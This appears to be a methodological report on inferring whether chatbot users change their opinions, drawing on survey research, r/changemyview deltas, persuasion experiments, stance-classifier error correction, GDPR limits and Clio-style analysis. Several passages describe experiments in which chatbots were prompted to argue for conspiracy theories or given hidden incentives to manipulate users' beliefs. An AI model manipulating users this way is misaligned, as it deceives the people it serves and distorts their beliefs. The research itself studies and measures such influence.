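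The three chatbots that did as instructed moved belief by similar amounts in both directions, but posts shifted more after chats against the theory. After those chats, the share of participants who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After chats in favour of it, that share rose by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, and with Gemini the change was not statistically detectable. The correlation between a person's change in belief and the change in her post, weighted by how likely she was to share it, was 0.41 when the chatbot argued for the theory and 0.34 when it argued against. Part of the mismatch between beliefs and posts comes from the weighting, since someone can write what she thinks and decline to publish it. But even among people whose private belief had not moved toward the chatbot's side, the posts shifted more after chats against the theory.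 A researcher with only the posts would have wrongly concluded that the chatbots were much better at lowering average belief in conspiracy theories than at raising it.

A user who types "ok, makes sense" may have come to agree with the chatbot, or may have just wanted to end the conversation. Survey researchers study a similar problem called acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and another group whether social conditions are more to blame than individuals. A majority of each group agreed with the statement it was given. Researchers usually attribute acquiescence to politeness or to the fact that agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection, and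 both explanations seem to apply to someone messaging a chatbot on a phone.

Survey designers can partly correct for automatic agreement by wording half the statements for a position and half against it, so that the agreement cancels out. An analyst of chat logs can't do this, because the chatbot has already chosen the wording. A user who types "ok" agrees with whichever side the chatbot's answer took.

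Echoed vocabulary causes a similar error. Suppose the chatbot has described rent control's side effects as "supply distortions", and the user writes "how would a city offset the supply distortions and keep the cap?" She has picked up the phrase and may accept that the side effects exist, but she still wants the cap. This is expected on Du Bois's account, since people routinely build replies from the previous speaker's words, even when they disagree. Any measure based on similarity to the chatbot's wording will count her reply as movement toward the chatbot's position.

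### Whether the belief outlasts the chat

Even a sincere statement describes a belief at one moment. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a shift in people's stated values had mostly disappeared by the end of the next task. Costello and colleagues deliberately caused a much larger reversal. In their study, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for a conspiracy theory and raised belief in it by 13.6 points on average. After participants learned that the chatbot might have lied and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

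One participant in a related study had chosen the theory that governments spread chemical trails from aircraft to control behaviour. Her belief rating rose from 49 to 99 after the first chat, then fell to 10 after the second. A transcript of the first chat alone would show her becoming steadily more convinced and calling for people to stand up to those in power, which would be a very misleading record of her view by the end of the same sitting. Most users of ordinary chatbots get no such correction, so their beliefs may last longer, but an analyst can't tell whether they do from a log that ends with the conversation.

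### People who state a position twice

Most users never state a second position that an analyst could compare with the first. The reasons other users have for stating one can badly distort the result.

Let $p$ be the share of users who really change their minds, $r_c$ the chance that a changed user restates her position, and $r_s$ the chance that an unchanged user does. The share of measurable users who appear to have changed is

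$$\frac{p\,r_c}{p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_s}$$

Suppose 1,000 users state a view at the start and 100 of them change it. If 30% of the changed users say so and 5% of the others restate their view, the log contains 30 changed users and 45 unchanged ones, so 40% seem to have changed their minds. The percentages could be reversed if people who feel they have lost an argument go quiet and people who disagree keep arguing. The log would then contain 5 changed users and 270 unchanged ones, for an apparent rate under 2%. The true rate is 10% in both cases. A larger sample would not help, because we cannot tell from the log what share of changed users ($r_c$) or unchanged users ($r_s$) state their current view.

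Experiments avoid this by requiring everyone to answer twice, but they select people in other ways. Costello and colleagues kept only participants whose starting belief was strictly between 25 and 75, which makes sense for comparing persuasion in two directions. People who volunteer a view on rent control to a chatbot probably include many who feel strongly about it. A company could ask a random sample of users for their opinion before and after a conversation. This would at least show how much the volunteers differ from other users, though people who answer pop-up questions are also a self-selected group.

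### The delta on r/changemyview

The Reddit forum r/changemyview, a large collection of online arguments, does contain people's own reports of changing their minds. A user posts an opinion with at least 500 characters of reasoning and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains how and why their view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms each delta and keeps a public ranking of the users who have earned the most.

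Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, collected about 20,600 of these discussions from January 2013 to August 2015 and used the delta as a label for successful persuasion. The delta suits this purpose because the original poster awards it, and does so for a particular argument. The original post also gives the poster's starting position in her own words. Most of the conditions that are doubtful in a chat log therefore hold here, because the forum's rules require the poster to state her own view on a known proposition and to say explicitly when it changes.

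Later researchers have kept using it. *Attentive Interaction Model* (2018) models changes of view from the forum's discussions, and *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) uses deltas to identify persuasive challengers. *ARGUS* (2026), which studies storytelling in arguments, still relies on Tan and colleagues' corpus. Much of what this research has established therefore comes from people arguing with each other on one English-language forum more than ten years ago.

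The delta is also an imperfect label. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, separate full reversals from modified positions and from concessions, where a poster accepts a good point without changing her mind. A delta can't distinguish these because it is either there or not, and Freeborn and colleagues think it almost certainly understates smaller shifts. A missing delta is even weaker evidence, because the poster may have been persuaded and not said so. The posters are also unusual, since they have to accept that they might be wrong before they begin. Even so, Tan and colleagues found that about 70% of the active discussions ended without a delta, and that a challenger had virtually no chance of earning one after more than five rounds with the poster.

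Ordinary chats have no equivalent. Nobody asks the user to state her opinion and reasons first, or expects her to say when she changes her mind. If the chatbot's summary convinces her that rent control backfires, she will most likely just ask her next question. An analyst can search for sentences such as "I hadn't thought of that, you've changed my mind", or for expressions of regret, as a study of conversations with Claude does, but either search finds only people inclined to say such things. A company could add a button that works like the delta, but some users would press it for the same reason they type "ok, makes sense".

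### Comparing models with people's own reports

Researchers can use the forum's deltas to test whether language models recognise persuasion. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) paired each of 3,016 replies that had directly earned a delta with a reply to the same post that had not. They showed eight models the original post and one reply at a time, and asked whether the reply would change the poster's view.

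In one version, the models played the part of the poster, and they agreed only slightly with the real posters. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so random guessing would have been wrong in about 50% of cases. The models were wrong in 41% to 46%.

In the other version, the model judged as an outside observer, as a stance classifier does when reading a log. All eight models then missed more of the real changes of mind and raised fewer false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the most. It missed deltas in 8.0% of all judgments as the poster and in 38.2% as an observer. Only half of the replies had earned a delta, so as an observer it missed about three quarters of the changes. An analyst could measure a large or a small amount of persuasion in the same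 text by rewording one instruction.

The models also differed from the posters in the kinds of arguments they favored. Posters were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new vocabulary, whereas the models favored replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. Purely emotional replies had persuaded posters 42% of the time, but the models predicted this in 24% of cases on average. Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the humans, so taking a majority vote among several models, a popular way to improve labels, would leave much of the error in place.

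Some of the disagreement must come from the labels, since a reply without a delta may have persuaded the poster a few messages later, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The task was also harder than reading a log in one respect, because the models never saw how the poster responded. Freeborn and colleagues gave models more of the conversation, cutting each discussion at a random point and asking for the probability that a delta would follow. Two versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, did slightly worse than the study's reference forecast, even after the researchers adjusted the models' outputs using a small amount of data. This was still prediction, whereas an analyst with a finished chat can see what the user wrote afterwards. The best test of reading finished conversations comes from a different kind of dataset.

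### PUPPET

PUPPET pairs complete conversations with participants' stated beliefs before and after. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (*The Hidden Puppet Master*, 2026) recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Each person chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. Participants then discussed their question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again.

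The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions. In four of them, the chatbot had a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The incentive was harmful in two (to push commercial products, for instance, or make the user dependent on the chatbot) and socially beneficial in the other two. The remaining two conditions had no hidden incentive. In each pair, the chatbot had the participant's profile in one condition but not the other. Participants who faced a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving toward the harmful belief.

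Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, counting movement in either direction. Because people moved both ways, the average rating rose by only 3.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 22.

Shen and colleagues first tried four existing methods for detecting manipulation or scoring persuasion. Only one of the scores, a rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, correlated significantly with the size of people's belief change, and the correlation was weak (0.137). A chatbot could use obviously manipulative language without changing anyone's belief, or change someone's belief a lot without triggering any detector. This matters for log studies because the chatbot's half of a conversation is much easier to analyse, partly because there is more of it. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants wrote about 120 words per conversation, while the chatbots produced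 between 820 and 2,580.

The researchers then asked four models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript, the statement and the starting rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, which corresponds to explaining about a fifth of the variation in change between people. That is well above chance, so the transcripts contain some information about people's beliefs.

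A typed message shows very little about how much an individual's belief has changed. GPT-4o's predictions from the transcripts missed by 14.3 points on average. Guessing that nobody had changed would have missed by 15.7, the average change. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, working without personal information, did worse than that guess, missing by 15.9 and 16.6. They did better on a measure that penalises large misses more heavily, but the typical error was still about 20 points or more. Giving the models each participant's age, personality scores and moral values made no consistent difference.

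The models were also given the starting rating, which an analyst of ordinary logs lacks. Someone who starts at 95 has much more room to fall than to rise, so a model could predict part of the change without reading the chat. Measuring what the transcript adds would require comparing these predictions with predictions made from the starting rating alone. The setting was favourable in other ways too, since every conversation covered one known subject and lasted at least five turns, and nobody pasted in a newspaper column. Accuracy on real logs is likely to be lower.

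Prediction worked best for GPT-4o when the chatbot had a harmful incentive and the user's profile (a correlation of 0.54). When the chatbot had the profile and a beneficial incentive, all four models did worse, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that obvious steering produces more predictable changes. If so, models reading logs will be worst at detecting subtle influence, which users are also least likely to notice.

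### Surveys and averages

A fair objection is that this standard is too strict. A survey answer is also an expressed stance, and nobody has direct access to belief. Shen and colleagues note that self-reported belief can be biased and may not match what people do. The order of the questions may also affect the answers. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, includes a condition in which participants rate their belief before they are asked to elaborate on it, rather than after, to test whether the timing produces some of the measured change. Analysts also usually want to know about a population, and an average can be accurate even when most individual readings are poor.

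How well this defence works depends on the kind of error. Write a user's expressed stance as $s = b + e$, where $b$ is what she believes and $e$ is the error, from misreading, insincerity or anything else. Let $a$ be the chatbot's side, +1 for and −1 against. Averaging over users, the measured movement toward the chatbot's side is

$$\overline{a\,(s_1 - s_0)} = \overline{a\,(b_1 - b_0)} + \overline{a\,(e_1 - e_0)}$$

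The left side is what the analyst calculates, and the first term on the right is what she wants to know. If the errors are unrelated to the chatbot's position and average zero, the last term shrinks as the number of users grows. With 10,000 users and an error of about one step on the five-point scale in each person's measured change, the average would be accurate to roughly a hundredth of a step. Errors from essays and role-play can average out this way if people request essays against the chatbot's position as often as essays that support it.

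Errors from politeness and echoing don't average out across users, because they lean toward the chatbot's position. Suppose nobody changes their mind, but 15% of users end with something like "ok, makes sense", and the classifier scores each of these replies as one step toward the chatbot. The average measured drift is then 0.15 steps regardless of sample size, and a larger sample only makes the analyst more confident in it. Politeness alone could therefore produce an apparent effect about a third as large as the opinion shift of about 0.44 steps that Wu and colleagues measured in their experiment.

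A model's own bias can also remain after averaging over many people. In PUPPET's sample of over a thousand people, the average rating rose by 3.3 points, but GPT-4o predicted an average rise of 2.0 and Llama 3.1 70B predicted 6.1. An analyst could estimate and correct such a bias by asking some users directly what they believe.

Surveys are better evidence of belief than chat logs because someone other than the chatbot asks the question, and can word it in opposite directions. An analyst of logs can come a little closer to a survey by ignoring bare acknowledgments and counting a change only when users give a reason of their own or state the new view unprompted in a later session. Each rule excludes some users, and those who remain will be the most talkative.

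## Errors in automatic stance classification and how to correct for them

A million conversations are too many to read, so log studies use software, usually a prompted language model, to label them. A filter first selects conversations in which the user takes a position, and a model writes down the proposition at issue. A stance classifier then labels the user's first and last stances on that proposition, followed by the stance of the chatbot's replies. Finally, a short calculation turns the labels into a drift score. Each step can add errors, and the calculation can turn random errors into apparent drift.

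### Where the errors come from

A strict filter keeps only users who state their views outright ("I support rent control because...") and drops users who hint at their views, though these users may be easier to sway. A loose filter also includes school essays, pasted articles and role-play, where the words express someone else's view.

The target also has to stay the same for every label in a conversation, or a change of topic will look like a change of opinion. *Templated or fully synthetic?* had models label a prompt's topic and intent before showing them the stance options for that topic. It asked human annotators to label what the prompt asks, not what a good answer would say, and to choose "unclear" when no other label fits.

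Stance is harder to classify when the target is a claim than when it is a topic. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested five ready-made models on 2,584 messages from Chinese conversations between people. All five scored lower on claims than on noun phrases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 fell from 78 to 71 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on each label. Drift studies still need claims as targets, because a topic such as "rent control" is too vague.

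On these conversations, GPT-5.6 agreed with the human annotators' labels 74.7% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 agreed 72.5% of the time. GPT-5.6 scored 79.7 on conversations of two messages and 68.2 on those of six or more. Accuracy also fell as conversations got deeper on *C-MTCSD* (2025), an earlier Chinese dataset. Li and colleagues switched the models' reasoning off and gave GPT-5.6 up to 100 messages per request, so a more careful set-up might do better. But a drift score needs two user labels, and if each is right 74.7% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only 56% of the time.

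Most stance classification errors involve the label "neutral". Only 35 of GPT-5.6's 655 errors confused "favor" with "against". A labelled switch between "favor" and "against" is therefore much better evidence of stance drift than a labelled move to or from "neutral".

If a classifier mislabels the chatbot's stance, the measured drift can change sign, so that a user who moved toward the chatbot seems to have moved away. Such errors could arise if the classifier favours text from its own maker's models. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked for this bias in a different task, judging whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue, and found almost the same net error for the model from the classifier's own maker as for the others.

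The drift calculation can turn classification errors into apparent drift. Suppose a user and a chatbot are both neutral throughout, so $u_0 = u_1 = m = 0$. If the classifier mislabels the first message as +1, the drift is (0 − 1) × sign(0 − 1) = +1. If it mislabels the message as −1, the drift is (0 + 1) × sign(0 + 1) = +1. Either mistake makes the user appear to move toward the chatbot. For users who start two or more steps away, one-step mistakes in opposite directions cancel, but many users start closer than that. An analyst can reduce this bias by labelling the first message with two different classifiers, using one label for the direction of the gap and the other for the size of the movement. This helps only to the extent that the two classifiers make different mistakes.

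### Labelling the user's words blind

A classifier given the chatbot's replies as context may mislabel the user's words as agreement. Suppose the chatbot argues that rent caps drive landlords out, and the user asks "so there'd be fewer flats?" The question is neutral, but the classifier may label it a concession because it follows that argument.

Language models seem prone to matching their stance labels to the stance of extra text in the prompt. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Kim, who added Wikipedia or web excerpts to stance-labelling prompts. This tendency lowered scores by up to 27.9 points across eight models. Beck and colleagues found that adding other tweets by the same user helped on one dataset and hurt on others.

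In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) had a language model infer Reddit users' stances toward AI models on a scale from −1 to +1. They then had a model rewrite the last message from the other person in the thread, adding arguments that answered the user's concerns, and left the user's own words unchanged. The average inferred stance rose from 0.18 to 0.26, while a plain paraphrase changed it by less than 0.01. The researchers had hidden the user's final message, so the model was partly guessing what the user would say. The effect would probably be smaller for a classifier that can read that message.

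Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label whether a participant had come to agree more or less with the motion, based on two consecutive messages from the participant and the chatbot's reply between them. Three of the authors reviewed the labels in 25 conversations and judged 90.2% of them correct. The review was not blind, however. The reviewers were checking labels the model had already given, and people tend to accept an answer they are shown. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports the same weakness in its own labelling form, which displayed the model's verdict.

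In a blind design, the analyst separates each user message from its conversation, deletes any text copied from the chatbot, and pairs the message with a neutral wording of the proposition. A program shuffles all users' messages, so the classifier can't tell whether a message came first or last. The classifier labels one message per request, because other messages in the same request would also give it context. A separate run labels the chatbot's replies without the user's messages. The program matches labels to conversations only at the end.

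A bare "yes, exactly" can't be interpreted without the turn before it, and neither can the "it" in "so it mostly backfires". Removing context can also bias labels. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), crowd workers gave a dialogue system's responses more positive ratings when they couldn't see the earlier dialogue, possibly because they had too little evidence to justify lower ratings. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) found that people rated the emotion in utterances differently when the utterances were in random order than when they were in context.

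A reasonable compromise is to give the blind classifier a "can't tell" label, send only the messages with that label to a second classifier along with the previous reply, and report the drift with and without those messages. If the drift appears only when the analyst includes them, it depends on remarks like "yes, exactly", which users also type out of politeness. The method of Zhang and colleagues also suggests a test, in which the analyst gives the second classifier the same user message after a reply rewritten to argue the opposite side. The label for "yes, exactly" should change, but the label for "I still think caps are fair" should not.

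### Rare drift and false alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when drift is rare. Sensitivity is the share of chats with drift that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of chats without drift that it leaves unflagged. Suppose 1% of 100,000 chats contain drift, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 95%. The classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 chats with drift and 4,950 of the 99,000 without. It therefore flags 5.85% of all chats, and about 15% of those flags are correct.

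The flags are a poor guide to individual users, but an analyst can still estimate the true rate from them. If $p$ is the share flagged, $\theta$ the true share, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, then

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false ones. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper:

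$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 1%, the true figure.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the classifier's specificity. If the true specificity is 94%, the classifier flags 6.84% of chats, and an analyst who assumes 95% gets a corrected rate of about 2.2%, more than double the true rate. If the true specificity is 96%, the same assumption gives a negative rate. If it is 94% and no chats contain drift, the corrected rate is still about 1.2%.

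Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a lot of labelling. With 1,000 hand-labelled chats without drift, the uncertainty about specificity alone gives the 1% a margin of about ±1.6 percentage points. Reducing that margin to ±0.2 points would take about 63,000 such chats. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction more carefully. The researchers labelled 164 calibration pairs, found a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, and resampled both figures 10,000 times so that the final intervals included their uncertainty.

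A specificity of 95% is also optimistic for drift detection. At the accuracy Li and colleagues measured, a program that flags any change of label would raise far more false alarms than that figure implies, because one misread message is usually enough to trigger one. Flagging only switches of side would raise fewer, but it would miss people whose views softened or hardened. Low sensitivity causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on detecting faults in customer-service-style agents, describes a detector that flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the true rate from such a result.

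### Errors that follow the chatbot's stance

The Rogan–Gladen correction also requires error rates to be the same across all the chats, which they may not be. Suppose half of the users talk to a chatbot that favours rent control and half to one that opposes it. The replies influence the classifier, so it scores users' final stances 0.1 steps too high in the first group and 0.1 too low in the second. The errors average zero over all the chats, but they widen the gap between the two groups by 0.2 steps. The gap would widen by the same amount if each chatbot had really moved its users 0.1 steps toward its own position. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the general result that errors correlated with the groups being compared shift the estimated difference even when they average zero overall.

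Random errors do less damage in such a comparison than errors that vary with the chatbot's stance, which make the chatbot seem to have influence it doesn't have. If random errors affect only the users' final stances, they make the estimated gap less precise but don't bias it. If they affect the labels for the chatbot's stance, they put some users in the wrong group, which shrinks the gap and tends to hide influence. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls this attenuation bias.

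An analyst should therefore estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for chats in which the chatbot was for, against or neutral. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes a similar point about harmful posts, that error rates from a convenience sample will give the wrong correction if the posts that more people see are also harder to label.

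### Correcting with a small human-labelled sample

People can also label a random sample of the chats, and the analyst can use the sample to correct the classifier's total directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method that requires no assumptions about how the classifier works. For a simple average, the estimate is the classifier's average over all $N$ chats plus the average difference between the human label $y$ and the classifier's label $f$ in the $n$ sampled ones:

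$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

Suppose the classifier flags 5.85% of the 100,000 chats for drift, and people label a random sample of 1,000. In that sample, the classifier flagged 58 chats (5.8%) and people find drift in 10 (1.0%). The difference gives a correction of −4.8 percentage points, which lowers the estimate for all the chats from 5.85% to 1.05%.

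This estimate is unbiased, but the classifier's many false alarms add noise, so its margin of error is about 1.4 points either way. Using only the 1,000 human labels gives an estimate of 1% with a margin of about 0.6 points. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing how much weight to give the classifier. In this example the best weight is about 0.15, and the margin is only about 7% narrower than with human labels alone, so a classifier with these error rates adds little to an estimate of how common drift is.

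The classifier is more useful for choosing which chats people should read. If they label 500 of the 5,850 flagged chats and 500 of the 94,150 unflagged ones, and the analyst weights each group by its size, the margin of error falls to roughly 0.3 points. This figure is approximate because the 500 unflagged chats will usually contain at most one case of drift.

Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regressions, for example of users' final stance on the chatbot's stance. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each label with a corrected one:

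$$\tilde y_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is a prediction of the human label from the classifier's label and other data, $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the chat and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the chat was in the human sample. Suppose people label one chat in 100, and the prediction is simply the classifier's label. A chat that the classifier flagged wrongly keeps the value 1 if nobody labels it, and becomes 1 + (0 − 1)/0.01 = −99 if somebody does. A value of −99 is meaningless for a single chat, but of 100 wrongly flagged chats, on average one will be −99 and the other 99 will be 1, so they add up to the correct total of 0. The correction works even if the classifier's errors depend on the chatbot's stance.

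In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their correction method gives valid intervals if every chat has a known, non-zero chance of being labelled by a human, so labels from before a change of chatbot can't correct the results from after it. The method also treats the human labels as the truth. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about the war in Gaza, a language model's stance labels agreed with human ones 87% of the time, but a single person had done all the human labelling, so the figure measures consistency with that person's judgement. In studies of drift, at least two people should label each sampled chat, working blind.

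*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that uses three or more imperfect labellers and no human reference labels. This is appealing for private conversations, but it requires the labellers to make different mistakes, and the language models that Chen and colleagues tested tended to make the same ones.

### How much the choice of model matters

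An analyst's choice of model and prompt can also decide the result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks, including stance detection, from 21 published studies with 18 models and several prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, comparing the conclusions from the models' labels with those from human labels. Even the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

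For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one, so an analyst who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get it. On average, though, prompt style explained less than 1% of the variation in the risk of error that Baumann and colleagues could account for. Errors were most common when results were close to the threshold for statistical significance. Drift studies may often produce such results, since average shifts in opinion tend to be small.

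These models are now old, and error rates fell as models got bigger. But *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that frontier models still disagree with one another, so the choice of model still affects which mistakes are made. An analyst can limit the effect of these mistakes by choosing the model and prompt before seeing any results, and by reporting every combination tried.

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels. With 100 human labels alone, false positives occurred in about 10% of cases, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Design-based supervised learning reduced false positives to the expected level, but such corrections missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often. A corrected study that finds no drift may have had too few human labels to detect it.

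### Calibration on a consenting panel

Human labelling requires someone to read the chats, and the reader still has to guess what the user thinks. A panel of users who share their logs and answer opinion questions would address both problems. OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used a similar method to study a different subject. Users could answer an 11-question pop-up survey about how they saw ChatGPT, and the researchers linked the answers to internal user identifiers and compared them with automatic labels of the same people's conversations.

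A company could invite a random sample of users to rate twenty propositions every month, half worded for a position and half against. The classifier would label these users' chats without access to the ratings. Where a user had discussed one of the propositions, the analyst could compare the label with the rating and calculate the classifier's error rates separately for each stance the chatbot took. The ratings would measure stated opinion, so a mismatch might mean that the classifier had misread the message or that the user hadn't meant it. Having a person label the same messages blind would help to distinguish these two cases.

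Asking people for their views more often gives a finer check. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 after every message from the persuader, which gives a reference value for each turn. But such frequent questions remind people that they are being studied and may make them more careful to stay consistent. Even a monthly survey could prompt members to ask the chatbot about rent control. To test for this, the company could survey some members only at the end and check whether they had discussed the propositions less than the others.

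Researchers outside the chatbot companies have to ask people to donate their chat histories, and few people agree. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew on an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 recruits completed every step and donated their ChatGPT history. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) included only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes casual users.

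Donors also differ from other users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) studied users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and found that the 237 who donated logs had used the chatbot for longer, disclosed more about themselves and reported lower well-being than those who didn't. People who disclose more may also state their opinions more plainly, so a classifier could be more accurate on a panel of donors than on everyone else. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that error rates from one setting can be reused in another only if the labeller behaves the same way in both. Matching the panel to all users by age or country wouldn't guarantee that.

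A panel would also need to be large. If one member in twenty discussed a listed proposition twice in the same chat, 767 donors would supply about 38 usable cases, too few to measure specificity to within a few percentage points. Choosing propositions from subjects that members had raised in earlier chats would produce more cases, but would calibrate the classifier mainly on people who like to talk about politics.

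## What privacy protection lets analysts see

A record of how someone's opinions changed can reveal more than the chats themselves. A person might need hours to work out from a year of conversations that a user has lost her faith or begun to doubt vaccines, while a stance classifier could do it in seconds and store the result in a table that anyone with access can search. A drift score also shows which of her opinions changed and after what arguments, and a political campaign or a repressive government could use that information.

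### The law on inferred opinions

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless a listed exception applies. It gives the same protection to data about health, sexual orientation and several other matters. A chat about a medical treatment will often reveal why a person is interested in it, even though her view of the treatment is not health data in itself.

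Article 9 can cover stance labels even though they are inferences. In case C-184/20, decided on 1 August 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the article covers sensitive information that can be inferred, as well as what people have stated outright. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission put the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the names fell under Article 9 because readers can often infer a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name. In a 2023 case about Meta, C-252/21, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

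A company that stores "moved from for to against rent control" beside an account number is therefore very probably processing political opinions, even if the user never mentioned a party or the classifier misread her. A business interest in the data is not enough to justify this. The company could ask users for explicit consent, or rely on the exception for research and statistics, which requires an EU or national law that provides safeguards. Another exception, for information that people have plainly made public themselves, might cover some posts to Grok on X, but not private chats.

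Publishing only totals does not avoid the problem, because the software labels individuals before it adds up the results. But neither case involved a program that reads private chats, so it is less clear how a court would treat a label that exists on a server for a second and that nobody could trace to an account.

The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous information, so it also matters whether the published totals are anonymous. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tests for anonymity using draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board. No combination of details in the released data may be unique to one person, nobody should be able to match the data to other information about the same person, and the data must not support a specific conclusion about an individual. Anthropic tests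 against what the UK's privacy regulator calls a "motivated intruder", a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any public resource to do it.

### A change of stance inside Clio

Anthropic analyses Claude conversations with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how the tool uses Claude to read conversations so that researchers don't have to. The published runs have not measured stance drift, but a study of it would go roughly as follows.

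The analyst starts with a random sample of conversations and can have a model screen them with a yes-or-no question. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used such a question to pick out conversations about politics and voting. To study drift, the analyst would ask whether the user takes a position on the same issue more than once.

Claude then answers a set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, about each remaining conversation. One facet might be "On what issue did the user's position change, and how?" For the rent-control user, the answer might be "The user moved from supporting to opposing a legal limit on rents after the assistant described its effect on supply." The prompt limits the answer to two sentences and forbids personal details and proper nouns, so the answer omits the name of her city. It would also omit a politician's name, which is a serious loss because people hold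 many of their strongest political opinions about specific people.

A second model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The standard k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters, putting each conversation in exactly one. The answers "from supporting to opposing a rent cap" and "from opposing to supporting a rent cap" share all their words, so they could easily land in the same cluster. Analysts could then tell from the cluster's size that people had changed their minds, but not in which direction.

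Clio next deletes every cluster that contains too few accounts or too few conversations. For each remaining cluster, Claude reads a sample of 50 answers, along with 50 similar answers from outside the cluster, and writes a short name and a two-sentence description. The rent-control user might end up in a cluster named "Reconsider views on housing regulation". Claude then rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5. A 1 means the text could identify an individual, a 3 means it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, and a 5 means it contains nothing specific. Clio removes clusters that score below 3. The analyst sees the names, descriptions and sizes of the remaining clusters but none of the messages.

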